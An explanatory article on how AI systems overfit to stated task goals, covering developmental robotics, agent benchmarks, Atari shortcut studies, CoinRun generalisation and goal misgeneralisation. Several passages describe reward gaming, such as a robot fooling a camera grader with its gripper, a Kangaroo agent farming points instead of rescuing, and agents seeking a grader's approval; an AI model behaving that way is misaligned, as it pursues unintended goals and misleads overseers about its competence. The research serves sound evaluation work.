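# Overfitting to stated task goals in developmental AI: high scores without general competence

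## What it means to overfit to stated goals

Developmental AI is the attempt to build machines that acquire abilities gradually, through their own experience, as infants do. The field took shape around 2000 at the intersection of robotics, neuroscience and developmental psychology, and its researchers hope to build machines that can learn tasks their programmers did not anticipate. Progress toward this is hard to judge by watching a machine, so researchers specify tasks with goals and a scoring rule, and report the machine's score. These specified tasks stand in for a wider range of tasks, and general competence is the ability to do well across that wider range. A system overfits to the specified tasks when it scores well on them through features peculiar to them, so that its score overstates its general competence.

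### One pair of scores, two robots

Suppose a robot arm at the edge of a tray pushes a wooden block from the centre to a marked spot. Its builders write down ten target spots and count a push as a success if the block stops within three centimetres of the target. After a week of practice, the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, ten at each target, for a score of 0.9. A colleague then picks thirty targets that neither the robot nor its builders have seen and allows ten trials at each. The robot succeeds in 90 of 300 trials, for a score of 0.3.

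A lookup table could produce both the 90% success rate on the ten old targets and the 30% rate on the thirty fresh ones. For each old target, the robot has stored a sequence of motor commands that once worked. Given a fresh target, it replays the sequence for the nearest old one. Nine replays in ten leave the block on the old mark, and the tenth slips. Ten of the fresh targets lie within a centimetre of an old one, close enough for a replay that reaches the old mark to count as a success. The other twenty are too far away, so the robot misses them every time. With ten attempts at each fresh target, it succeeds in 90 of 300.

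A half-learned skill could also produce these scores. In this case, the robot can steer a block away from itself to any spot on the far side of the tray, but it has never learned to reach round the block and pull it back. Nine of the original ten targets lie on the far side, and so do nine of the thirty fresh ones. The robot succeeds every time on those targets and never on the rest, so it scores 90 out of 100 on the original set and 90 out of 300 on the fresh set.

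The two robots need different treatment because one has a skill to extend and the other has none. To tell them apart, the colleague tests both on twenty more targets, all on the far side of the tray and at least ten centimetres from any of the original ten. The lookup table scores 0 and the half-learned skill scores 1. Comparing the original trials target by target would have given a misleading hint. The lookup table succeeded nine times out of ten at every target, while the half-skilled robot succeeded every time at nine targets and never at the tenth, and most people would guess that the more consistent robot was the sounder one.

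### Machines for tasks the engineer does not know

The pushing robot's builders started from a task, an approach the founders of developmental AI wanted to abandon. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) calls this usual procedure "manual" development. An engineer starts with a task that the engineer understands but the machine does not, designs a representation suited to it, writes a program that uses the representation, and runs it. Ordinary machine learning only adjusts the numbers inside a representation that someone has already designed. The paper proposes that the engineer instead design a body and a developmental program and switch the robot on, after which people raise it by interacting with it in real time. The program cannot be specific to a task, because its author does not know what the robot's future owners will teach it,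 so the robot has to form its own representations of whatever it encounters.

People pushed their early prototype, a robot called SAIL, along the corridors of a large building, after which it could find its own way in similar surroundings. A human minder encouraged or discouraged its behaviour by pressing a "good" or a "bad" button. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, drew the general lesson that designers should give a system basic mechanisms with which to develop and learn, rather than try to engineer intelligence into it. In many later systems, those mechanisms include some form of intrinsic motivation, a learning signal such as surprise or progress that the agent computes for itself.

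Weng (2008), in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, held that what a special-purpose machine can do in a specific setting mainly reflects the intelligence of its programmer. If so, a high score on a known task is poor evidence about the machine. Weng proposed instead using the scales with which clinical psychologists assess small children. In one item for two-year-olds, the examiner sets out five stalls marked with coloured cards, puts a black block in the black stall, and tries to get the child to place the red, green, blue and yellow blocks. The child passes by placing all four in any one trial, however much help came before. Weng was interested in how the child learns the task, which nobody explains in words. But an engineer who has read the test manual could program a robot arm to sort the blocks, and it would pass without learning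 anything.

A developmental machine might meet an unlimited range of tasks, so an examiner must choose some of them, and the chosen tasks become stated goals. Adding more tasks helps up to a point. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* proposes a very large number of carefully designed scenarios, partly inspired by developmental psychology, as milestones for robotics. A lookup table for ten thousand scenarios is much harder to write than one for ten, but a machine that relied on it could still pass without general competence, and builders can prepare for the scenarios once they are public.

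### The gap

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, supply notation for both of the quantities involved. Let f(M, t) be the performance of system M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Q be a probability distribution over all the tasks that matter, giving more weight to those that come up more often, and let S be the fixed subset that someone wrote down. One can then average performance over S, or one can take its expected value over Q. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap:

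G(M) = average of f(M, t) over the tasks in S − expected value of f(M, t) under Q

For the pushing robot, the first term is 0.9. We can't observe the second directly, but results on the thirty fresh targets give an estimate of 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the targets are a random sample of the places where people will want the block. The gap is therefore about 0.6, far more than chance in the choice of targets would explain. When the robot has trained on the specified tasks and the fresh ones are held-out tasks, which it did not see before the test, this estimate of the gap is called the generalisation gap.

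A positive gap does not by itself prove overfitting, because the specified tasks may be easier than the average task in Q. One check is to run a second robot that nobody has trained or tuned on the ten targets. If it scores 0.5 on them and 0.3 on the fresh tasks, then 0.2 of the first robot's gap probably comes from easy targets, and only the remaining 0.4 needs another explanation. Two systems may also have the same expected score while one fails on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones, so Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to plot success against difficulty and look at the shape of the curve.

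### Faults that resemble one another

Textbook overfitting concerns samples of a single task. Suppose the robot reaches all ten targets when the block starts in the exact centre, as it did during practice, but misses the same targets when the block starts two centimetres to the left. The robot has learned a shortcut, a rule that earns the score but fails when an irrelevant feature of the task changes. New trials with the same targets are enough to reveal it.

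An agent can pass that check and still be overfitted to the task set. A robot trained on ten targets might cope with every starting position and still fail on an eleventh target. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) give the example of a software agent that scores highly on a set of Python programming problems but cannot program in any other language. Testing it on new Python problems would not reveal this. The paper adds that whether this is a fault depends on what the agent is for.

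A wrongly written reward is a different problem. Every score needs a grader, which is a program, model or person that turns behaviour into a number. Suppose the pushing robot's grader is a camera program that records a success whenever it detects something red on the target, and both the block and the gripper are red. The robot learns to rest its gripper on the target and leave the block where it was. It scores 0.95 on the ten original targets and 0.95 on the thirty fresh ones, so the measured gap is zero. Held-out tasks can't reveal the error because the same faulty grader scores them, so someone has to check where the block is.

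### Through the learner and through its developers

The most familiar way to overfit is through training. Each practice push changes the robot's internal settings in whatever direction raised the score at one of the ten targets. A stored string of commands raises that score just as well as a skill does, so the robot may learn either unless something else in the design favours the skill.

Builders can cause overfitting too. A builder who tries a dozen camera angles and learning rules, and keeps whichever does best on the ten targets, has fitted the robot to those targets even if it never practised on them. Builders can also write the answers in. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as more serious than test questions leaking into a language model's training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent, and many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred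 tasks. In principle, a lookup table could score 100 per cent on such a benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including a forum and an online shop. STeP, the top agent on its leaderboard in 2024, scored 35.8 per cent, more than double the score of the best agent WebArena's creators had tried. STeP's developers had written policies by hand for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several tasks involve visiting a user's profile on the forum, and STeP's policy was to add a fixed ending to the web address, which stops working if the site changes its address scheme. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' choices were sensible for their purpose, which was to combine policies for tasks known in advance. They criticise the leaderboard, because a company using it to choose a web agent would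 have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Developmental AI has a rule that bears on this second route. *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a Michigan State University page, lists two hallmarks of autonomous mental development: the program is not specific to any task, and the skull stays closed throughout the brain's lifetime of learning. If a robot's skull were closed, its builders could not repair a representation after a bad test. They could still scrap the robot and start another with a better-chosen program, which is how most tuning works in practice.

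### Skill, and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, built a definition of intelligence around these problems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. The paper defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The measure has to account for priors (what the system has before it starts learning), experience (how much it practises) and generalisation difficulty (roughly how far the test situations are from the practised ones). A robot whose builders typed in ten strings of commands has acquired no skill. Suppose two pushing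 robots have the same built-in knowledge and are tested on the same fresh targets. If one reaches a score of 0.9 after a hundred pushes and the other after a hundred thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent.

Chollet also graded generalisation by its reach. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new instances from a familiar distribution, such as new targets on the same tray, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks and environments, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen, without further help from them. Chollet's example was a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation, the closest of the three to what Weng and colleagues wanted, extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system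 has met before.

Chollet drew another distinction that applies across these grades and matters more for test design. A situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developer, who can then have prepared the system for it. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both. If the pushing robot's builder had seen the list of thirty fresh targets and added a few stored pushes, the robot would still have met those targets for the first time on test day, but its score would not have been evidence of developer-aware generalisation. Only a test that the developers have not seen can provide that evidence, and Chollet applied this idea in the ARC grid puzzles.

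*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) distinguishes two ways of evaluating AI systems. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the job it was designed for, and suits specialised systems. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to establish what a system could learn to do, using exercises chosen as signs of an underlying ability, much as psychologists use intelligence tests. Most AI research uses task-oriented evaluation, which Hernández-Orallo says often evaluates the researchers more than the system. In his view, the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

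Even task-oriented evaluation needs more care than it usually gets. Evaluators can report a system's worst result over a class of problems, its best, or an average weighted by how likely each problem is. Researchers nearly always report an average, but Hernández-Orallo points out that when they test their own method on problems they picked themselves, the choice can be so biased that the average is really a best case. Where the tasks come from matters much more than how the results are combined. For example, reporting the worst case on the original ten targets would have given the lookup table 0.9 and the half-learned skill 0.

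Ability tests can be gamed in the same way, because they too consist of exercises that can have shortcuts. Psychologists protect their tests partly by keeping the questions from the people who will take them. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues propose also measuring adaptation itself. They object to one-off measurements on a battery of tests and would instead record how performance on a task rises with training time, how much the system retains, and how far old knowledge speeds up new learning. This would quickly catch the robot with ten typed-in pushes, because its score on a new target would never rise. It would be less likely to catch a robot whose builders had tuned its learning rule to pick up only pushing tasks quickly, unless the tests included other kinds of tasks.

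### How different the held-out tasks must be

Kapoor and colleagues turned that last point into a rule. The more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by intended level of generality and counted how many held out the kind of material their level requires. The last column of the table applies the rule to the invented robot.

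| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so | For the pushing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed conditions | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 | New trials on the same tray |
| One task, changing conditions | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 | A slippery tray, a heavier block |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | Stacking blocks, opening a drawer |
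| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | Finding its way around a building |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks pass, and that count is lenient, because Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit to benchmarks whose creators only said they intended to add a suitable held-out set. Seven had no held-out set and no announced plans for one. Many creators had not said how general their benchmark was meant to be, so sorting them took some guesswork and the individual rows are less certain than they look, but the overall pattern is clear. The single benchmark with the narrowest aim held out what it should, while only one of the ten with the two broadest aims did. Claims about developmental AI belong in the bottom half of the table, so success on new instances of practised tasks is very weak evidence for them. The held-out set should contain kinds of tasks absent from training, and preferably whole task families,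 which are groups of tasks that share a structure or a skill.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark developers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because it is far easier to design one test without them than to check whether each agent uses them. They also acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every change in conditions that an agent will meet.

### Whether there is any general competence to overstate

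The idea that a score can overstate general competence assumes that general competence exists. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, deny that "general" is a coherent aim. They argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player compared with other humans but a poor one compared with an ordinary chess program. Because evolution equipped humans for a narrow range of tasks that mattered to survival, they argue, a definition of general intelligence modelled on humans contradicts itself. They also argue that no finite system could meet a definition that covers every computable task, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

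Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argues that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

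The appeal to the theorems is weaker than it sounds. Hernández-Orallo had explained that they hold only if the class of problems includes every possible problem and shuffling the problems leaves their probabilities unchanged, so that a problem and its opposite are equally likely. Problems that come from physical processes and living creatures don't meet these conditions, so one method can be better than another on average over them. The theorems therefore don't rule out a system with wide competence in the real world. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this, since they themselves advise making assumptions about the class of problems that matters.

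In place of general intelligence they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the capacity to adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, and it is also close to what the developmental roboticists wanted. The developmental side had accepted part of the criticism long before. Lungarella and colleagues report that Rodney Brooks and others, who were building humanoid robots in the 1990s, worked from the assumption that human intelligence is less general-purpose than people usually think.

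Dhar and colleagues make the opposite criticism, keeping "general" and dropping "intelligence". They compared language models' scores on two versions of the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a measure of which answers people prefer, and found that a model ahead on one was not necessarily ahead on the other. This is a problem for anyone who treats ARC as a measure of all-round usefulness, though a mismatch between two measures does not show which of them is at fault. They also imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The one who assumes that only handball and badminton are worth mastering gets a robot that fails at polo, while the one who trains for the whole range gets a robot that does well at all three. The example illustrates the gap well, but it supports generality less than they want, because the successful robot is tested only on sports it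 has practised, which leaves open how it would do at another sport, such as tennis.

Neither criticism removes the gap. Goldfeder and colleagues say they leave "useful" undefined, so anyone who wants to measure speed of adaptation will have to choose some useful tasks and time the system on them. Builders can then tune a system to adapt quickly to those tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of evaluation, but somebody must decide what the sample should represent. Specialised systems can have the gap too. A laundry-folding robot is of little use if it folds only the ten shirts on its test, and the pushing robot, which is highly specialised, had a gap of 0.6.

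The objection does show that a gap has no definite size until someone specifies the range of tasks. Suppose a customer will only ever want blocks pushed forwards, to places at least ten centimetres from any on the builders' list. For that customer, the half-learned skill has an expected score of 1 and a gap of −0.1, because the robot does better on these tasks than it did on the test. The lookup table has an expected score of 0, and its gap grows to 0.9.

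## Video games: high scores that do not survive small changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The agent starts out acting more or less at random and learns to repeat actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Video games suit this kind of learning because their scores can serve as the reward and a computer can play them day and night.

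The most widely used collection is the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Its creators meant it to test general competence, meaning that one learning method should do well at as many games as possible without information specific to any of them. In 2015 a system called DQN, a neural network that learned from the screen image, reached human level at a large share of the games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), later agents passed human scores at all of them. The learning method was general, but researchers usually trained a separate network for each game and reported its score on that same game, which is like judging the pushing robot only on its ten practised targets.

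### Fitting the learner to the test

In 2011, before DQN existed, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described how reinforcement-learning research can overfit to its tests. They called this evaluation overfitting in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, and they worried most about overfitting by designers. Their example was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a designer could submit an algorithm that follows it from the first step without learning anything, and it would outscore every algorithm that really learned. Honest designers overfit in a milder way by tuning their algorithms repeatedly, which is especially easy when a simulator supplies unlimited data.

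Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring agents on many environments drawn from a distribution, written G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one such test, from a series of reinforcement-learning competitions, an agent has to hold a simulated helicopter near a fixed point in wind that differs in each trial and isn't known to the agent in advance. However long the designer practises, they still have to submit an agent that can adapt to the wind.

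The test can be open or secret. In an open test, the designer knows G and can draw practice environments from it freely. This works if G matches the range of conditions that matter, but G is often only a guess at that range, and designers can overfit to the guess. In a secret test, the designer gets a fixed set of practice environments, and a trusted third party runs the evaluation on others. This protects better against overfitting but suits one-off competitions, because nobody can keep the distribution secret for years while researchers compare new methods with old ones.

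To show that the choice of test matters, Whiteson and colleagues compared ways of dividing an agent's measurements, such as a car's position, into cells. One method used a fixed range for each measurement, and another worked out the range as it ran. The adaptive method has no advantage on a single environment, because the designer can look up the range. The researchers therefore took three standard tasks, including Mountain Car, and randomly stretched, shifted and distorted the measurements. They tuned each method on 25 versions of a task and tested it on 100 new ones. The adaptive method clearly beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched a "cheater" that knew the correct range every time. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the distribution of versions to favour adaptation, so the experiment shows only that a test on many environments can detect an ability that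 a test on one would miss.

### A recording that beats a learner

Atari games allowed a cruder form of overfitting. The console had no source of randomness, so in the original Arcade Learning Environment a game always began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had built to exploit this. It stores a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and what followed, and one attempt is enough to learn exactly what a sequence scores. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random move to look for a better one, and does not need to interpret the screen.

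The Brute plays back a recorded sequence of actions. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points at Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 at Space Invaders, against 673. It did worse than DQN at the other three games compared, but in an earlier evaluation under different rules it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of the 55 games in a benchmark meant to measure general competence.

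Machado and colleagues' answer was sticky actions. At each time step the game sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

- with probability 1 − ς, the game executes the agent's new action;
- with probability ς, it executes the previous action again.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* sets ς to 0.25, so at each step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. A stored sequence that changes action a hundred times then has about one chance in three trillion (0.75 to the power of 100) of running exactly as recorded. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. The score of the Brute, which replays stored sequences, fell to 308 at Asterix and 148 at Space Invaders, close to what random play earns. DQN scored 3,123 and 687, almost the same as before.

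Earlier precautions were weaker. Some researchers began each game with a random number of idle moves, and others started from positions that a human player had reached. In both cases the game is deterministic from then on, so Brute-like methods still do well, and in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the idle moves have no effect. Sticky actions became popular, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turned them on by default after its developers found that they usually lowered scores but did not change the ranking of DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow.

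Sticky actions force the agent to respond to the screen, but the colours, the maze and the opponent's habits remain as they were in training, and the agent may rely on any of them. Sticky actions also do not stop designers from tuning their methods to the sixty or so available games. Machado and colleagues recommended choosing settings on one group of games and testing on the rest, as the environment's creators had done, but found that later researchers often chose settings on the whole set and sometimes tuned for each game separately.

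### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer does the same on the other side. Agents trained on Pong win nearly every point, but their scores alone don't show whether they do it by following the ball.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents whose reasoning people can read. The system turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses a move with a decision tree that uses only those relations. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so its height and the ball's have a correlation above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers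 on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable signal.

An ordinary neural network has no tree to read. Maps of the screen areas that most influenced such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were tracking the right objects. But when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent while leaving it in play, both ordinary and readable agents dropped to about the level of random play. A missing paddle might confuse even an agent that did watch the ball, because the screen looks unfamiliar. A second alteration, called LazyEnemy, provides stronger evidence because it keeps every object in view. The opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which breaks the link between paddle and ball. Agents failed at this version too.

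The readable agents were easy to repair. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both ordinary Pong and the version with a hidden opponent. This showed that the shortcut was not necessary to play the game. However, the repair depended on a person being able to read the tree and see what was wrong with it.

### Easier games, lower scores

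The same group then looked for such shortcuts in many more games. The games' source code is not public, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. For LazyEnemy, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 the collection had more than 224 variations on 33 games.

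Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of a game, where a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues chose changes that should make a game easier or leave it as hard as before. They took agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games and tested them on the original and altered versions without further training. They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, one game per person. After excluding incomplete sessions, they had data from 128 players. Each player practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15.

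The table gives scores on the original and altered versions for two kinds of agent and for these players. PPO and IMPALA are standard training methods.

| Game and alteration | PPO agent | IMPALA agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
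| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Because an alteration can change how many points are on offer, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of a random player before comparing. If M is a player's score and R the random player's score, then

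change = [(M altered − R altered) − (M original − R original)] / |M original − R original|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agent's margin over random play shrank by 85 per cent, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's margin grew by about 55 per cent, from 5.4 to 8.4. People improved at 13 of the 15 games, slipped a little at Bank Heist, and did clearly worse at Ms Pac-Man, though their scores there fell less than the agents' did.

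These results show that the agents' skill depended on features a person would treat as incidental. They are weaker evidence of how far people are ahead. The players had practiced for about half an hour before they met the altered game, so part of their improvement may come from practice, and no comparison group kept playing the original. The players were also beginners with little skill to lose, and they could learn during the altered session, while the agents could not. On the altered Pong, the PPO agent scored −15, only slightly worse than the people's −12.

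The failure in Kangaroo has a different cause. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent earns more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. That policy earns nothing when the monkeys are gone. The agent had learned what the score rewarded, but the score was a poor stand-in for the rescue. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the baby, their readable agents completed the level.

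IMPALA agents held up best among the ordinary networks. They kept their score in Freeway and most of it in Pong, and their average across the altered games stayed above that of expert human players. But they lost more than half their margin over random play in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the way IMPALA collects data and updates the policy helps, but they did not test this.

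Giving the agent a list of objects also helped. Changes of colour barely affected these agents, and those that used decision trees lost less than 30 per cent at 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how objects behaved still hurt their performance. Some of this robustness comes from the builders, who decided in advance what should count as an object. Blüml and colleagues expect agents to start overfitting to their variations too as these become popular.

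### Levels generated on demand

Instead of altering a finished game, researchers can write one that generates new levels automatically. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving monsters that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others of exactly the same kind.

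The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which nearly every game was on a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. They used two networks, a small one of the type used in DQN and a deeper one designed for IMPALA. The figures below are the percentages of levels solved.

| Levels in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
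|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the generalisation gap is about 33 percentage points for both networks. An agent can learn much that is true only of those hundred levels. The small network's score on its own training levels falls from 99.5 to about 90 as the number of levels grows, which suggests that the near-perfect score came partly from remembering particular levels. The gap is under two points with 16,000 training levels for the small network and with 4,000 for the deeper one.

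Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and looked for other ways to narrow the gap. Several standard techniques from image recognition helped: penalising large weights in the network, switching off random parts of it during training, rescaling its internal signals, and covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Making the agent's play more random helped more than any of these, whether by replacing some of its moves with random ones or by rewarding it for varying its choices. Combining the techniques from image recognition gave only a small further gain, so they may all act on the same weakness.

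Randomness helps more in some games than in others. Cobbe and colleagues report that Zhang, Vinyals and others trained agents on generated mazes and found that sticky actions often failed to prevent memorisation. The number of levels an agent must train on to generalise also varies. In Cobbe and colleagues' own maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of those mazes but 87 per cent of new ones. The gap closed only when agents trained on around 100,000 mazes.

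*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the same pattern in Procgen, a suite of generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. By this measure, training on enough generated levels solved the problem.

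### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and the agents had apparently learned to go right.

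This is hard to see from the raw score because an agent heading right often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could be because the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues similarly computed how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often, so it may have had some influence on where they went.

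Ordinary held-out levels could not have revealed the problem. They came from the same generator as the training levels and, though they differed in other ways, had the coin in the same place. An agent that ignored coins could therefore solve 98 per cent of both the training and the held-out levels, giving a generalisation gap of zero.

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in three other games:

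- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent went on heading for that corner after they moved the cheese.
- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- In a maze of keys and chests, only opening chests earned reward, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

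### Losing the skill or keeping the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible, as when it dies or gets stuck in CoinRun. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. Both failures produce low scores, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agent does.

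Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run. One explanation is that the behaviour serves some reward function R, though we do not know which. The other is that it comes from a "device", a policy d that does not aim at anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possibilities:

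p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight the analyst gives each possible reward function or device before seeing the behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average. An agent that runs smoothly to the end of level after level is easier to explain as having the goal of moving right than as a device with no goal.

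The answer depends on the weights, and for a full-sized game the sums can be impossible to compute. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid world. In CoinRun, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. They also tested whether the agent was heading right or was attracted to the wall at the end of the level, and the results suggested it was heading right.

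Some failures in the altered Atari games are plainly failures of capability. A PPO agent that scores 391 at Breakout scores 4 when the paddle and ball are red, and random play scores 1, so the agent can no longer play. Pong is harder to classify. *HackAtari* treats reliance on shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation, and one could describe the Pong agent as skilfully lining up its paddle with the opponent's. It seems simpler to say that the agent still aims to return the ball but has a bad way of finding it. The definition won't settle such cases unless someone calculates the two probabilities.

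Lack of skill and pursuit of the wrong goal call for different kinds of variety in training. Training on more levels gave CoinRun agents the skill to survive on new ones, but the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to produce robust skills as a precondition of goal misgeneralisation, since an agent without such skills cannot pursue any goal competently in a new place. They also argue that pursuing the wrong goal is the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. This claim about danger is an extrapolation from their games, which illustrate how a capable agent can come to pursue the wrong goal.

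The agent's reward fitted both goals equally well, and only the designers knew which one they meant, so one can argue that the agent did nothing wrong. People who see a coin in a game expect to collect it because they have met coins before, but the agent had no such background. The yellow line is an even clearer case, because nothing in the training indicates whether colour or shape matters. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and call the choice of the gem a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Blaming the training set instead of the agent does not solve the practical problem, and the same ambiguity can arise when a language-model agent earns reward from a grader and learns to seek the grader's approval.

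In CoinRun, agents ignored the coin far less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the moved-coin experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The agent in the cheese maze needed more variety. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The 2023 follow-up instead let its agent continue learning on levels with a moved coin, without telling it which outcomes earned reward. That agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

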